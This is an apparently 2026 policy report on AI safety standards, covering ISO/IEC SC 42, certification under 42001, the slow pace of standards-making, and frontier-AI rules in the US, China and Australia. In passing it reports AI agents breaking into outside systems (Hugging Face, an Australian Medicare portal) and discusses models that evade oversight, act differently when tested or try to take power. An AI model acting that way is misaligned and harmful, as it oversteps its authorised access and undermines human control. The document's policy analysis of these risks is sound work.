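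China's regulator claims that the country has led 78 international AI standards, but how much influence this shows depends on what the regulator counted. The figure almost certainly includes work at bodies other than SC 42, such as the ITU, because SC 42 had published only 40 documents as of September 2025 and was working on another 61. China holds one of SC 42's 19 leadership posts, compared with Ireland's four.

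Leading a project doesn't guarantee that other countries will accept the result. From 2019 Huawei and its Chinese partners promoted "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocols, at the ITU. Western governments and the IETF objected, and the ITU did not adopt it. Having a Chinese secretary-general doesn't give China control of the ITU's committees either. In 2022 the ITU's member states elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to succeed China's Houlin Zhao, with 139 of 172 votes.

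Chinese companies don't always act as a bloc either, although they face pressure to do so. In a 2016 vote at 3GPP, the industry partnership that writes mobile phone standards, Lenovo initially supported a 5G technology preferred by the American company Qualcomm instead of the one Huawei backed. When the story spread in China two years later, critics called Lenovo unpatriotic, and its founder publicly defended its conduct and urged Chinese companies to stick together.

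By Büthe and Mattli's reasoning, a centralised national system should help China at ISO, because China can learn of proposals early and respond with a single position. But this doesn't give China other countries' votes. The advantage is probably largest on subjects where few other countries send experts, because whoever writes the first draft then faces little opposition.

### What keeps poorer countries and civil society out?

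The main barrier is the amount of work. SC 42's 61 active projects are spread over 11 working groups, and a country with only a few AI specialists can't follow them all. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that some experts, paid generously by large technology companies, spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five.

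Experts usually pay for their own travel, and some national bodies charge membership fees. These costs are trivial for a multinational company but serious for a charity or a small country's standards body. Discussions are in English, which puts delegates who work in other languages at a disadvantage when arguing about fine differences in wording.

Outsiders also have trouble seeing the texts. Most finished standards are behind a paywall, and committee drafts are generally available only to participants. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to JTC 21's documents. European campaigners who also want to influence the international texts have to follow SC 42 as well as JTC 21, which roughly doubles the work.

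### Which remedies have worked?

Paying people to take part has the best record. The EU funds four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental groups in European standards work. The consumer group ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, for all their standards work, not just AI. According to the Commission, ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and ETUC has led the committee's inclusiveness group since 2023. Small Business Standards, which received €1.65 million, convenes the group drafting the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The four still have no vote, and the environmental group mostly monitors the AI work, but the funding has clearly given the organisations more than a marginal role. Roberts and Ziosi found few comparable grants for academics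 or for participants from the Global South.

Liaison status is cheaper but gives less influence. ISO lists 28 outside organisations as SC 42 liaisons, including Consumers International, ETUC, UNESCO and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, but no government AI safety institutes. The OECD has used its liaison status to get its own project into SC 42's programme, though an organisation still needs staff to use its access.

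Remote work has made attendance easier. About 250 people attend SC 42's main meetings, half of them online. National membership has grown too, although interest in AI would probably have increased it anyway. The abstentions that Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described suggest that online access isn't enough when a country has nobody with time to read the drafts. NIST and Britain's AI Standards Hub have tried letting outsiders comment on drafts without joining a committee, but some civil society interviewees doubted that this would give them real influence.

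ISO also encourages twinning, in which a developing country shares a post or a committee's secretariat with a more experienced country. SC 42's list of officers shows no such arrangement. The best precedent is ISO 26000, a 2010 standard on social responsibility, whose development the Brazilian and Swedish national bodies led together. Countries could send experts from six groups, including labour, consumers and non-governmental organisations, and about 450 experts from 99 countries took part. The work took five years, and the standard contains only guidance, so no company can get a certificate for following it.

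## What AI standards have international bodies produced, and can they keep pace?

SC 42 has published many documents, but most deal with older kinds of AI. In December 2020 it had 6 published documents and 22 in progress, according to an archived ISO page. By June 2026 the ISO catalogue listed 43 published and 49 in progress. SC 42's September 2025 plan listed more active projects, 61, probably because it includes preliminary work that the catalogue leaves out.

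Twelve of the 43 published documents are about data quality or big data. None of the 43 titles mentions generative AI, which writes text or makes images, even though ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The titles of five unfinished documents do. One of these documents adds generative AI to the basic vocabulary of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The committee gave that project a 36-month timetable in April 2024, with publication due in October 2026, and the vote on the enquiry draft had closed by June 2026.

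ISO/IEC TS 25568, guidance on the risks of generative AI, is also unfinished. It seems to be the guideline on problems like deepfakes and poisoned models that China's market regulator says it developed with several other countries, according to the state news agency Xinhua. By the regulator's count, 49 of the 78 Chinese-led standards are for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing, and only 29 are on more general subjects.

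Roberts and Ziosi note that, outside ISO and IEC, IEEE is working on criteria for evaluating large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The ITU's AI standards are mostly about telecoms networks.

### What the three main texts require

ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems, is the only one of SC 42's three main governance texts that a company can be certified against, because the other two contain guidance and no requirements. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as aligned with the approach of ISO/IEC 27001, a best-selling standard on information security.

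A company following 42001 first decides which of its AI systems and activities to include. Senior managers write an AI policy and make particular people responsible for carrying it out. The company then sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its systems against them, and considers how those systems could affect individuals and society. An annex lists 38 controls, covering subjects like documentation, data and suppliers, and the company must justify leaving any out. It then monitors the results, audits itself and corrects any problems.

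ISO/IEC 23894 gives more detailed guidance on managing risk. It adapts ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, to AI. The company identifies risks, estimates how likely and how serious they are, compares them with its own criteria, and decides whether to avoid, reduce or accept them. Most of the AI-specific material is in the annexes, which list sources of risk, such as heavy automation or a lack of transparency, and match the risk process to the stages of an AI system's life.

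ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment, focuses on the people an AI system affects. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans might record the chance of a fine in its risk assessment. In its impact assessment, it would record who could wrongly be refused a loan and how that would affect them. The guidance covers when to do an assessment, who should approve it and what to write down, including foreseeable misuse. ISO/IEC JTC 1 recommends it for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI.

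### What does a 42001 certificate show?

A certificate shows that an outside auditor examined the company's management system and found that it met the standard. The company has a policy, people responsible for it, and evidence that they follow their own procedures. This has some value because an auditor should catch a company that never assessed an obvious risk.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that any model is safe. Suppose two developers each have a model that can help with cyberattacks. One decides not to release any model that scores above a fairly low limit on a hacking test. The other sets its limit ten times higher, writes down its reasons and reviews them every year. Both could get a certificate, because the standard lets each company choose its own limit. A certificate can also cover only some of a company's systems, so a customer has to read its scope to see whether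 it includes a particular model.

Timing is also a problem. Management system certificates normally last three years, with a check each year, and a leading developer may release several models between checks. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees raised this problem with certifying models and suggested that certifying the organisation might make more sense. That's reasonable, but then nobody should read the certificate as a statement about the model.

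In July 2025, about a year and a half after 42001 came out, SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out what a certifier of AI management systems needs to know and do. Auditors who issued the earliest certificates had only the general rules for management systems and unfinished drafts to go on. Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, and Infosys, an Indian IT company, as early users of 42001, but they describe the standard as an exception to the low uptake of international AI standards.

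### A standard for testing generative AI

ISO/IEC 42119-8, proposed by Singapore, deals more directly with the models themselves. Two Singaporean government agencies, IMDA and EnterpriseSG, called it the first international standard of its kind in a press release, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), when SC 42 met in Singapore in April 2026. Voting on the proposal had already closed by June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. DIN, the German equivalent, dates the start of the project to 12 September 2025. The document will be a Technical Specification, not a full International Standard.

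BSI, Britain's national standards body, put the proposal online for comment as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*. It covers systems that take text in and give text back, and explains how benchmarking and red teaming complement each other. Benchmarks make it easy to compare systems, but they miss anything their tasks don't include. Red teamers change their approach as they go, so they can find failures nobody predicted, but two teams may find different ones. The document would give guidance on choosing between these methods, interpreting the results and writing them up.

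It deliberately leaves out numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts for a test. It also leaves out some kinds of attack, such as poisoning a model's training data, and concentrates on what people can do by typing prompts. These limits make the project manageable, but two laboratories could follow it and do very different amounts of testing. The restriction to text is probably a bigger problem, because AI companies now sell agents that browse the web, send email and write software, and a test of text answers won't reveal much about what those agents do.

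Singapore's role shows how a national method can become an international one. The proposal builds on tools that IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, had already made for domestic use, including a starter kit for testing LLM applications. It also draws on joint tests by government AI safety institutes. Other countries can change the proposal's text, which they could not do with the starter kit.

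In June 2026, two months after the Singapore meeting, ISO still listed the project at its first drafting stage, although the working group had prepared a draft. If the 36-month limit runs from September 2025, the project has until September 2028 to reach its final vote. The project relies on two other unfinished documents, one on red teaming and one on evaluating language systems, so late delivery of either could delay it.

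### What is missing for frontier AI?

Four things that matter a great deal for the most capable models do not appear in any title in SC 42's June 2026 programme. Each has a neighbour that covers part of the ground:

| Missing | Closest document | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A level of dangerous capability that should trigger action | ISO/IEC 42102, a framework for describing what AI systems can do (enquiry draft) | How much capability is too much |
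| Tests for loss of control, where a model evades or resists oversight | ISO/IEC TS 8200, on controllability (published), and ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight (final draft) | Whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test |
| Safeguards against theft of a model | ISO/IEC 27001, on information security | How strong the protection must be |
| Rules on when to stop training a model or withdraw it | ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | Almost everything, since the company sets its own limits |

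The gap is least certain for model theft. SC 27, the security subcommittee, handles much of the work on protecting AI systems, so SC 42's list alone isn't enough to establish whether a gap exists. A company can apply ISO/IEC 27001 to the files that make up a model, but it chooses its protections based on its own risk assessment. One company might prepare for ordinary criminals while another prepares for a foreign intelligence service.

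TS 8200 is less relevant to loss of control than its title suggests. It mainly concerns whether an operator can see an automated system's state and take over smoothly. That works for a machine that fails in ordinary ways but doesn't help much with a model that conceals what it is doing.

SC 42 doesn't seem to plan to fill these gaps soon. In the road maps that ISO/IEC JTC 1 published in September 2025, one working group listed a "potential AGI related topic" as five or more years away, referring to AI that can do roughly anything a person can. Another group planned to identify possible projects on AI agents within 36 months, although agents were already on sale when the road maps came out.

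### How long does a standard take?

Roberts and Ziosi give 18, 24 or 36 months as ISO's usual development times. The SC 42 documents whose dates are easy to check have been at the slow end of that range. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists the decisions from each SC 42 meeting. The publication dates come from SC 42's plan and, for ISO/IEC 42001, from Connected Automated Driving's *Standards List*.

| Document | Start | Publication | Months |
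|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, management systems | October 2020 | December 2023 | 38 |
| ISO/IEC 42005, impact assessment | April 2022 | May 2025 | 37 |
| ISO/IEC 42006, rules for auditors | October 2022 | July 2025 | 33 |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791, treating bias | October 2021 | October 2024 | 36 |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254, explainability | October 2020 | September 2025 | 59 |

The start date for 42001 is when SC 42 approved the project, and for the others it is when SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot. This leaves out a year of preparation for 42001, because SC 42 had set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019.

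AI changes a lot in three years. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where the length is how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Ten of those doublings fit into a 36-month project:

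36 ÷ 3.6 = 10, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024

So if the trend continued, time horizons would grow about a thousandfold while a committee wrote one standard. Even during an 18-month project, they would double five times, a 32-fold increase. METR's best result for a public model was 27 hours, and a thousand times that is around 14 years of full-time work. This isn't a forecast, since METR's tasks are mostly about software and nobody knows how long the trend will last. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate, because even if the doubling time lengthened to seven months, time horizons would grow 35-fold in three years.

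How much this delay matters depends on the standard's content. A benchmark whose hardest tasks take a person four hours would have been difficult for the best models of March 2025, which had a time horizon of about one hour. Today's best models would solve most of it, and a committee that chose those tasks in 2025 would not publish them until 2028. But the requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 to make somebody responsible for risk is as useful now as it was in 2023.

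### Should international bodies leave the frontier to others?

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that they mostly should. Their 2025 study drew on interviews with 50 people who write standards, work at rival institutions such as industry consortia, or use standards in governments and companies. It included outsiders because insiders have an interest in giving their own institution more work. One interviewee said that some standards-makers see every problem as a job for ISO.

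They used fairness in LLMs as their test case. Fairness is relatively easy to measure in an older AI system that sorts job applications into "interview" and "reject". Testers can compare how often it selects men and women, and developers can rebalance the training data or adjust the outputs. TS 12791 covers systems like this. An LLM produces text, though, so there may be no selection rate to compare. It might describe disabled people in a demeaning way without rejecting anyone. Many companies also build products on the same LLM, so a bias in the model can appear in all of those products, and it may look different in each language.

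Researchers hadn't agreed on how to measure or fix this, so a consensus body had nothing settled to write down. Roberts and Ziosi considered three ways forward:

- Newer organisations could replace the traditional bodies, as happened with internet standards. They rejected this, partly because the traditional bodies already have ties to governments and certifiers.
- The traditional bodies could make more use of fast-track procedures. Roberts and Ziosi thought this would weaken the consensus process and still be too slow.
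- The work could be split. ISO and IEC would standardise "trailing-edge" matters, meaning well-established problems and good management practice. Industry consortia and AI safety institutes would handle "leading-edge" ones, such as detailed tests for new models.

They favour splitting the work. For instance, an international standard might require a company to evaluate its model for certain harms, and a consortium like MLCommons would supply and update the benchmark. This fits ISO's existing shift towards more settled subjects, which began in the 1990s.

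This is a convincing account of what these bodies do well, but there is a serious objection to it as a plan for AI safety. Most of the danger comes from frontier AI, and the groups that would take charge of it have a much narrower membership than ISO. A few companies and a few governments, most of them rich, would decide what counts as a dangerous capability and how to test for it. Most countries would vote only on the less important questions. If people trust international standards because many countries help write them, this arrangement gives up that advantage for the most dangerous systems.

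Waiting for researchers to agree before drafting a standard may not work either. By the time they agree on how to test one generation of models, companies may have stopped selling it. A committee that then spends three years drafting could always be writing about obsolete systems.

Fairness is also an unusually difficult example, because countries disagree about what it means. Roberts and Ziosi acknowledge that their case may not generalise. Very few governments want a chatbot to help somebody make a biological weapon, or want thieves to copy a powerful model. They might still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but they would start much closer to agreement than they do on discrimination.

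Roberts and Ziosi are probably right that a three-year process can't keep detailed tests current. They are less convincing on frontier safety as a whole, because parts of it don't depend on what the latest model can do. For example, SC 42's project ISO/IEC 25870 covers what information an AI incident report should contain. Countries could agree on that now, and it would still be useful after several more generations of models. The same is true of rules on who should have access to a model for testing, or how long a developer should keep records. 42119-8 also shows that an international committee can work on fairly new systems if it limits itself to methods and leaves others to set the numbers.

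### Would faster formats help?

Technical Specifications are the obvious option for faster publication, and they make up 18 of SC 42's 49 unfinished projects in the June 2026 catalogue. Their record on speed so far is discouraging. TS 12791 took as long as a typical full standard, and TS 6254 took almost five years. A Technical Specification skips the final vote by all national bodies, but this saves a few months at most, and the experts still have to agree on a text. Its main advantage is that a committee can publish it before the subject has settled.

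A second possibility is to list the approved tests in a living annex, which a small group would keep up to date. The main text would stay fixed and go through the normal process. ISO already does something like this with country codes, which a maintenance agency can change without reopening the whole standard. For AI, the main text could require developers to run the current tests for dangerous capabilities, and the group could replace a test as soon as models got too good at it.

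This could cut the delay from years to weeks, but it would make the agency very powerful. Adding a country code is usually uncontroversial once the United Nations has recognised the country's name, whereas replacing a safety test could decide whether a company may sell its product. Countries would want to know who appoints the agency and how to appeal its decisions, and arguing over this could take as long as writing the standard. Developers can also train their models on any test the agency publishes, so it would have to keep some tests secret and ask everyone to trust it.

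The adoption process in the new ISO/IEC rules could be quicker still. A four-week ballot, a 12-week enquiry vote and six weeks for publication add up to 22 weeks if all goes well, about one and a half of METR's doubling times. But the process is quick because someone else has already drafted the standard, so it loses some of the broad participation that is supposed to make an international standard trustworthy.

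Process standards like 42001 contain little that could go out of date, but a company can comply with one and still release a dangerous system. It might be sensible to combine an international process standard that requires every developer to set and publish its thresholds with a regularly updated annex for the tests. Outsiders could then at least compare companies' thresholds, even if countries never agreed on a common one.

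European regulators found several of the international standards inadequate for the EU's AI Act, so faster standard-setting alone would not have met their needs.

### The Seoul summit

The three big international standards bodies, ISO, IEC and the ITU, issued a joint declaration on AI, the Seoul Statement, on 2 December 2025. It has little to do with how quickly standards are developed. They issued it at a two-day summit hosted by South Korea's standards agency, where ISO expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries (*International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit*, 2025).

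The three bodies committed to take the social side of AI into account when writing standards, improve their understanding of how standards relate to human rights, build a more inclusive community around the work, and cooperate with governments and companies on training. All four commitments respond to real criticisms, particularly the first, because technical committees handle disagreements about values badly. But ISO's account gives no deadlines or targets, and none of the commitments deals with frontier models or with how long standards take to develop.

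Little in SC 42's programme can be clearly traced to the Seoul summit. Its most relevant projects, guidance on societal concerns and a template for documenting ethical issues, were under way before the summit. There is clearer evidence of the training. Around the April 2026 meeting in Singapore, the American national body helped run a course for Southeast Asian countries, and ISO held a workshop for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries. IMDA and EnterpriseSG don't say whether the course or the workshop came out of the Seoul commitments.

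*Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing* (Ler, 2026) reports that, at the same meeting, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, named three priorities for standards: keeping pace with AI, inclusiveness, and more attention to testing. The workshops should help with inclusiveness, but they are unlikely to speed up the next draft because newcomers need time to learn the process.

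## How do the United States, China and other countries set their own AI safety standards?

A national government can write an AI safety standard much faster than an international committee. At ISO and IEC, just the ballot on whether to start a project can take 12 weeks. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a framework for testing frontier models, and the White House finalised it in August. But the framework is secret, so only officials and a select group of companies know what it requires.

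### NIST, CAISI and the secret framework

American standard-setting for AI used to be more open. NIST, a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 after holding workshops and opening drafts to public comment, including from people outside the United States. The framework divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). Like ISO/IEC 42001, it lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. Many foreign organisations already followed NIST in other fields, especially cryptography, where its record is strong but includes one notorious failure.

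The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, signs agreements with AI developers, evaluates their models and helps write guidelines for evaluating models well. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in 2025 to replace the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute. Congress has never put CAISI into law, although one bill would, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Until that happens, a future secretary could close it or give it a different job. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) argues for making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety.

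Trump's June order relied more on the security agencies. It gave work to NIST, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), but the NSA's director decides which models cross the classified threshold.

The consultation was private as well. The White House was in advanced talks with developers by 1 July and had sent them a draft by 27 July, according to press reports collected in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported the same day that officials had no plans to publish it. The agencies probably needed the developers'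 technical knowledge, but the government would be testing these same companies' models.

Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller AI labs were unhappy about being left out. A lab that might build a covered model next year cannot find out what the government would expect of it. On 9 September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

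### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short voluntary agreement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of protection. Technical controls should monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an external auditor checks this independently. A board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

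This is a sensible structure, similar to the way large companies check their accounts. But the accord has no penalties, and the signatories didn't settle who chooses the auditors or which standards the auditors should apply, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

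The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the White House's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. According to Stan's list, each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a public timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

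The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted by Reuters. Anthropic has reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. An auditor could check fairly objectively whether such incidents have happened again. A minimum standard for alignment in general is much harder to write, and six companies could easily write six different ones. The December commitments don't require the companies to publish their standards.

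The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so their internal standards may converge. If that happens, a few American developers will have written a common standard for frontier AI without any government or standards body voting on it.

### The developers' own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July 2026 that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. Hassabis wanted the industry to provide most of the money, so that the organisation could afford top experts and enough computing power for large tests. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and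 Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

SAFA's standards would cover model tests, auditors and the reporting of safety incidents. It isn't clear what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules. In late September it was still a plan, and its working group was considering candidates for chief executive.

SAFA would be weaker than FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator to which it has been compared. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules, and American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. SAFA would have no such supervisor, and a developer that disliked its standards could presumably stay out. Stan reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but that the effort stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

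Bill Gates and others have said that self-regulation won't be enough. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez has an obvious commercial interest, but the concern is reasonable because a test that requires a lot of computing power could be a minor cost for Google and a serious one for a smaller rival. Gomez also said that the real dispute is over who writes the rules, who can take part and whose interests the rules protect. Supporters of multinational standards make almost the same argument about countries instead of companies.

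### State laws

American states have already made some safety duties binding. California and New York passed laws in late 2025 that require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, by 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate. It adds a yearly independent audit, which no other American AI law had required, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026). The governor said he would sign the bill, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

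Illinois' SB 315 applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They must explain how they apply industry standards, how they measure a model's capabilities and the chance of a catastrophe, and how they respond to incidents, according to NPR Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). California's law also requires developers to explain how they take account of national and international standards. A company could cite ISO/IEC 42001 in these explanations, so the laws give international standards a small legal role. But the company still sets its own limits, and the Illinois auditor mostly checks whether it kept to them.

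A coalition of startups and small AI companies objected that audits would be too expensive for firms with few or no lawyers. This is a weak objection to SB 315, because hardly any such firm would meet its $500 million revenue threshold. A more reasonable concern is that laws will define the same terms differently. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act. The California and New York laws require a "catastrophic risk" to involve a single incident, but the federal draft did not. The draft's definition of a "critical safety incident" also omitted a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls. A company could therefore have to report something under one text but not another, even within one country.

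The state laws also affect what Congress can pass. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed all three state measures, argued in Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that safety advocates won't give up strong state laws for a weak federal one.

### Three bills in Congress

Three federal bills would go much further than the accord. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

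| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Audits and disclosure, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Federal approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with safety standards set by the government |

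Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable when their models' unintended behavior harms others. It would also let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which could effectively ban fully automated AI research. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Models could advance a great deal in that time, so a national law can lag behind the technology much as an ISO standard can.

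The FRONTIER Act has changed a lot since Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July. The original would have barred states from imposing certain new obligations on developers. An outline that Trahan released on 19 November keeps state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not signed on to the new version.

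A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after certain incidents. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. However, the bill might not have applied to that breach because of its definitions. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, while the breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

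Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which makes some kind of AI law more likely. They would still normally need the signature of Trump, who has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### China's committees and ministries

China's government is more directly involved in writing standards. Technical committees draft national standards under the Standardization Administration of China. The most important committee for AI safety is TC260, which covers cybersecurity and works closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. TC260's members include companies, universities and state research institutes. Some foreign companies, including Microsoft, have taken part since 2016, but foreign governments have no vote.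 A different committee handles China's work in SC 42, and the industry ministry set up its own AI standards committee in 2024.

Chinese national standards have two main types. Those with numbers starting "GB" are mandatory, and those starting "GB/T" are recommended. A ministry proposes a mandatory standard and organises the drafting, and the State Council, China's cabinet, either approves it or authorises another body to do so. Mandatory standards are supposed to cover matters like health, safety and national security. In WTO terms, they are technical regulations. One of them, GB 45438, has required companies since September 2025 to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

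A recommended standard can also be hard to avoid. A company generally has to register a chatbot with the regulator before offering it to the Chinese public. Officials judge the application partly by the security requirements for generative AI that TC260 issued in February 2024. A recommended national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654, followed in 2025.

Unlike most international AI standards, TC260's requirements contain specific numbers. Under the 2024 version, a company needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It had to test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and at most 5% of a set that it should answer. The 5% limit is useful because it prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse almost everything.

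The test's list of 31 risks starts with violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. An ISO committee would never have agreed on that list, and few foreign governments would treat a 90% score as evidence that a model is safe, however carefully the company did the test.

TC260 covers frontier risks mainly in its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, guidance it published in September 2024 and revised a year later. The framework gives serious attention to loss of control, including the possibility that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and try to take power from humans. It also warns that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 version makes preventing loss of control one of its principles, and recommends grading risks by a system's purpose, intelligence and scale of use. But it sets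 no threshold for any dangerous capability, and TC260 has been far less precise about biological weapons than about political speech.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a more recent report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, covers risks whose consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. For these risks, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping a way to shut the system down. Zeng Yi, a prominent Chinese AI researcher, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and the contributors included people from Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and BSI. The report explicitly doesn't represent any country's position, but its recommendations are fairly close to what the American bills propose. The two countries' experts may therefore disagree less about frontier risks than about what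 chatbots should be allowed to discuss.

### Australia's plan

Australia is trying to regulate frontier developers that are mostly based abroad. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 10 November the government published the recommendations of a review into the incident and announced a plan for mandatory safety rules.

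*Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists six duties for companies that want to operate in Australia. They would have to keep their models secure throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluations, report incidents rapidly, publish a safety framework and adapt when the rules change. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and Australia's AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

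The government calls the rules the Australian AI Standards, but they would be regulations. It hasn't published a draft law, defined a frontier company or a serious risk, or decided what "rapidly" means. It could answer some of these questions by citing international standards, as it did when it adopted ETSI's security requirements for connected devices. SC 42's unfinished project on what an AI incident report should contain might be particularly useful.

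Companies may hide incidents to avoid punishment, so one of the review's 18 recommendations was to explore legal protections for companies that report them. The government accepted the recommendation but didn't mention these protections when it announced the new rules. They seem worth including, since a foreign regulator may have few other ways to learn what happened inside an American lab.

### The case for national standards

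Speed is the easiest advantage to demonstrate. The United States wrote a testing framework in about two months, and Australia had a plan about two months after it learned of the Medicare breach. China's TC260 took a year to revise its safety framework. Governments can move this fast partly because they choose whom to consult, which is harder to count as an advantage. The speed is also mostly limited to guidance and plans, since laws can take much longer.

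Governments also have knowledge that they can't share with an international committee. The NSA could base a cyber test on secret information about real attacks, but it couldn't hand that test to SC 42, where China has a vote. Developers may be more willing to give one trusted agency a model with its safeguards removed. This is probably the best argument for national standards, at least for tests involving cyberattacks or weapons. It is much weaker for rules about incident reports or company management, where few of the important facts are secret.

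Unlike ISO, a government can also enforce its standards by fining companies or taking products off the market. China can keep a chatbot from launching, and the American bills would let the Commerce Department block a release. For now, though, the federal framework and the accord are voluntary. Smaller countries have less leverage, because a developer might rather leave a small market than change how it builds its models. Australia's plan depends on companies deciding that the Australian market is worth those changes.

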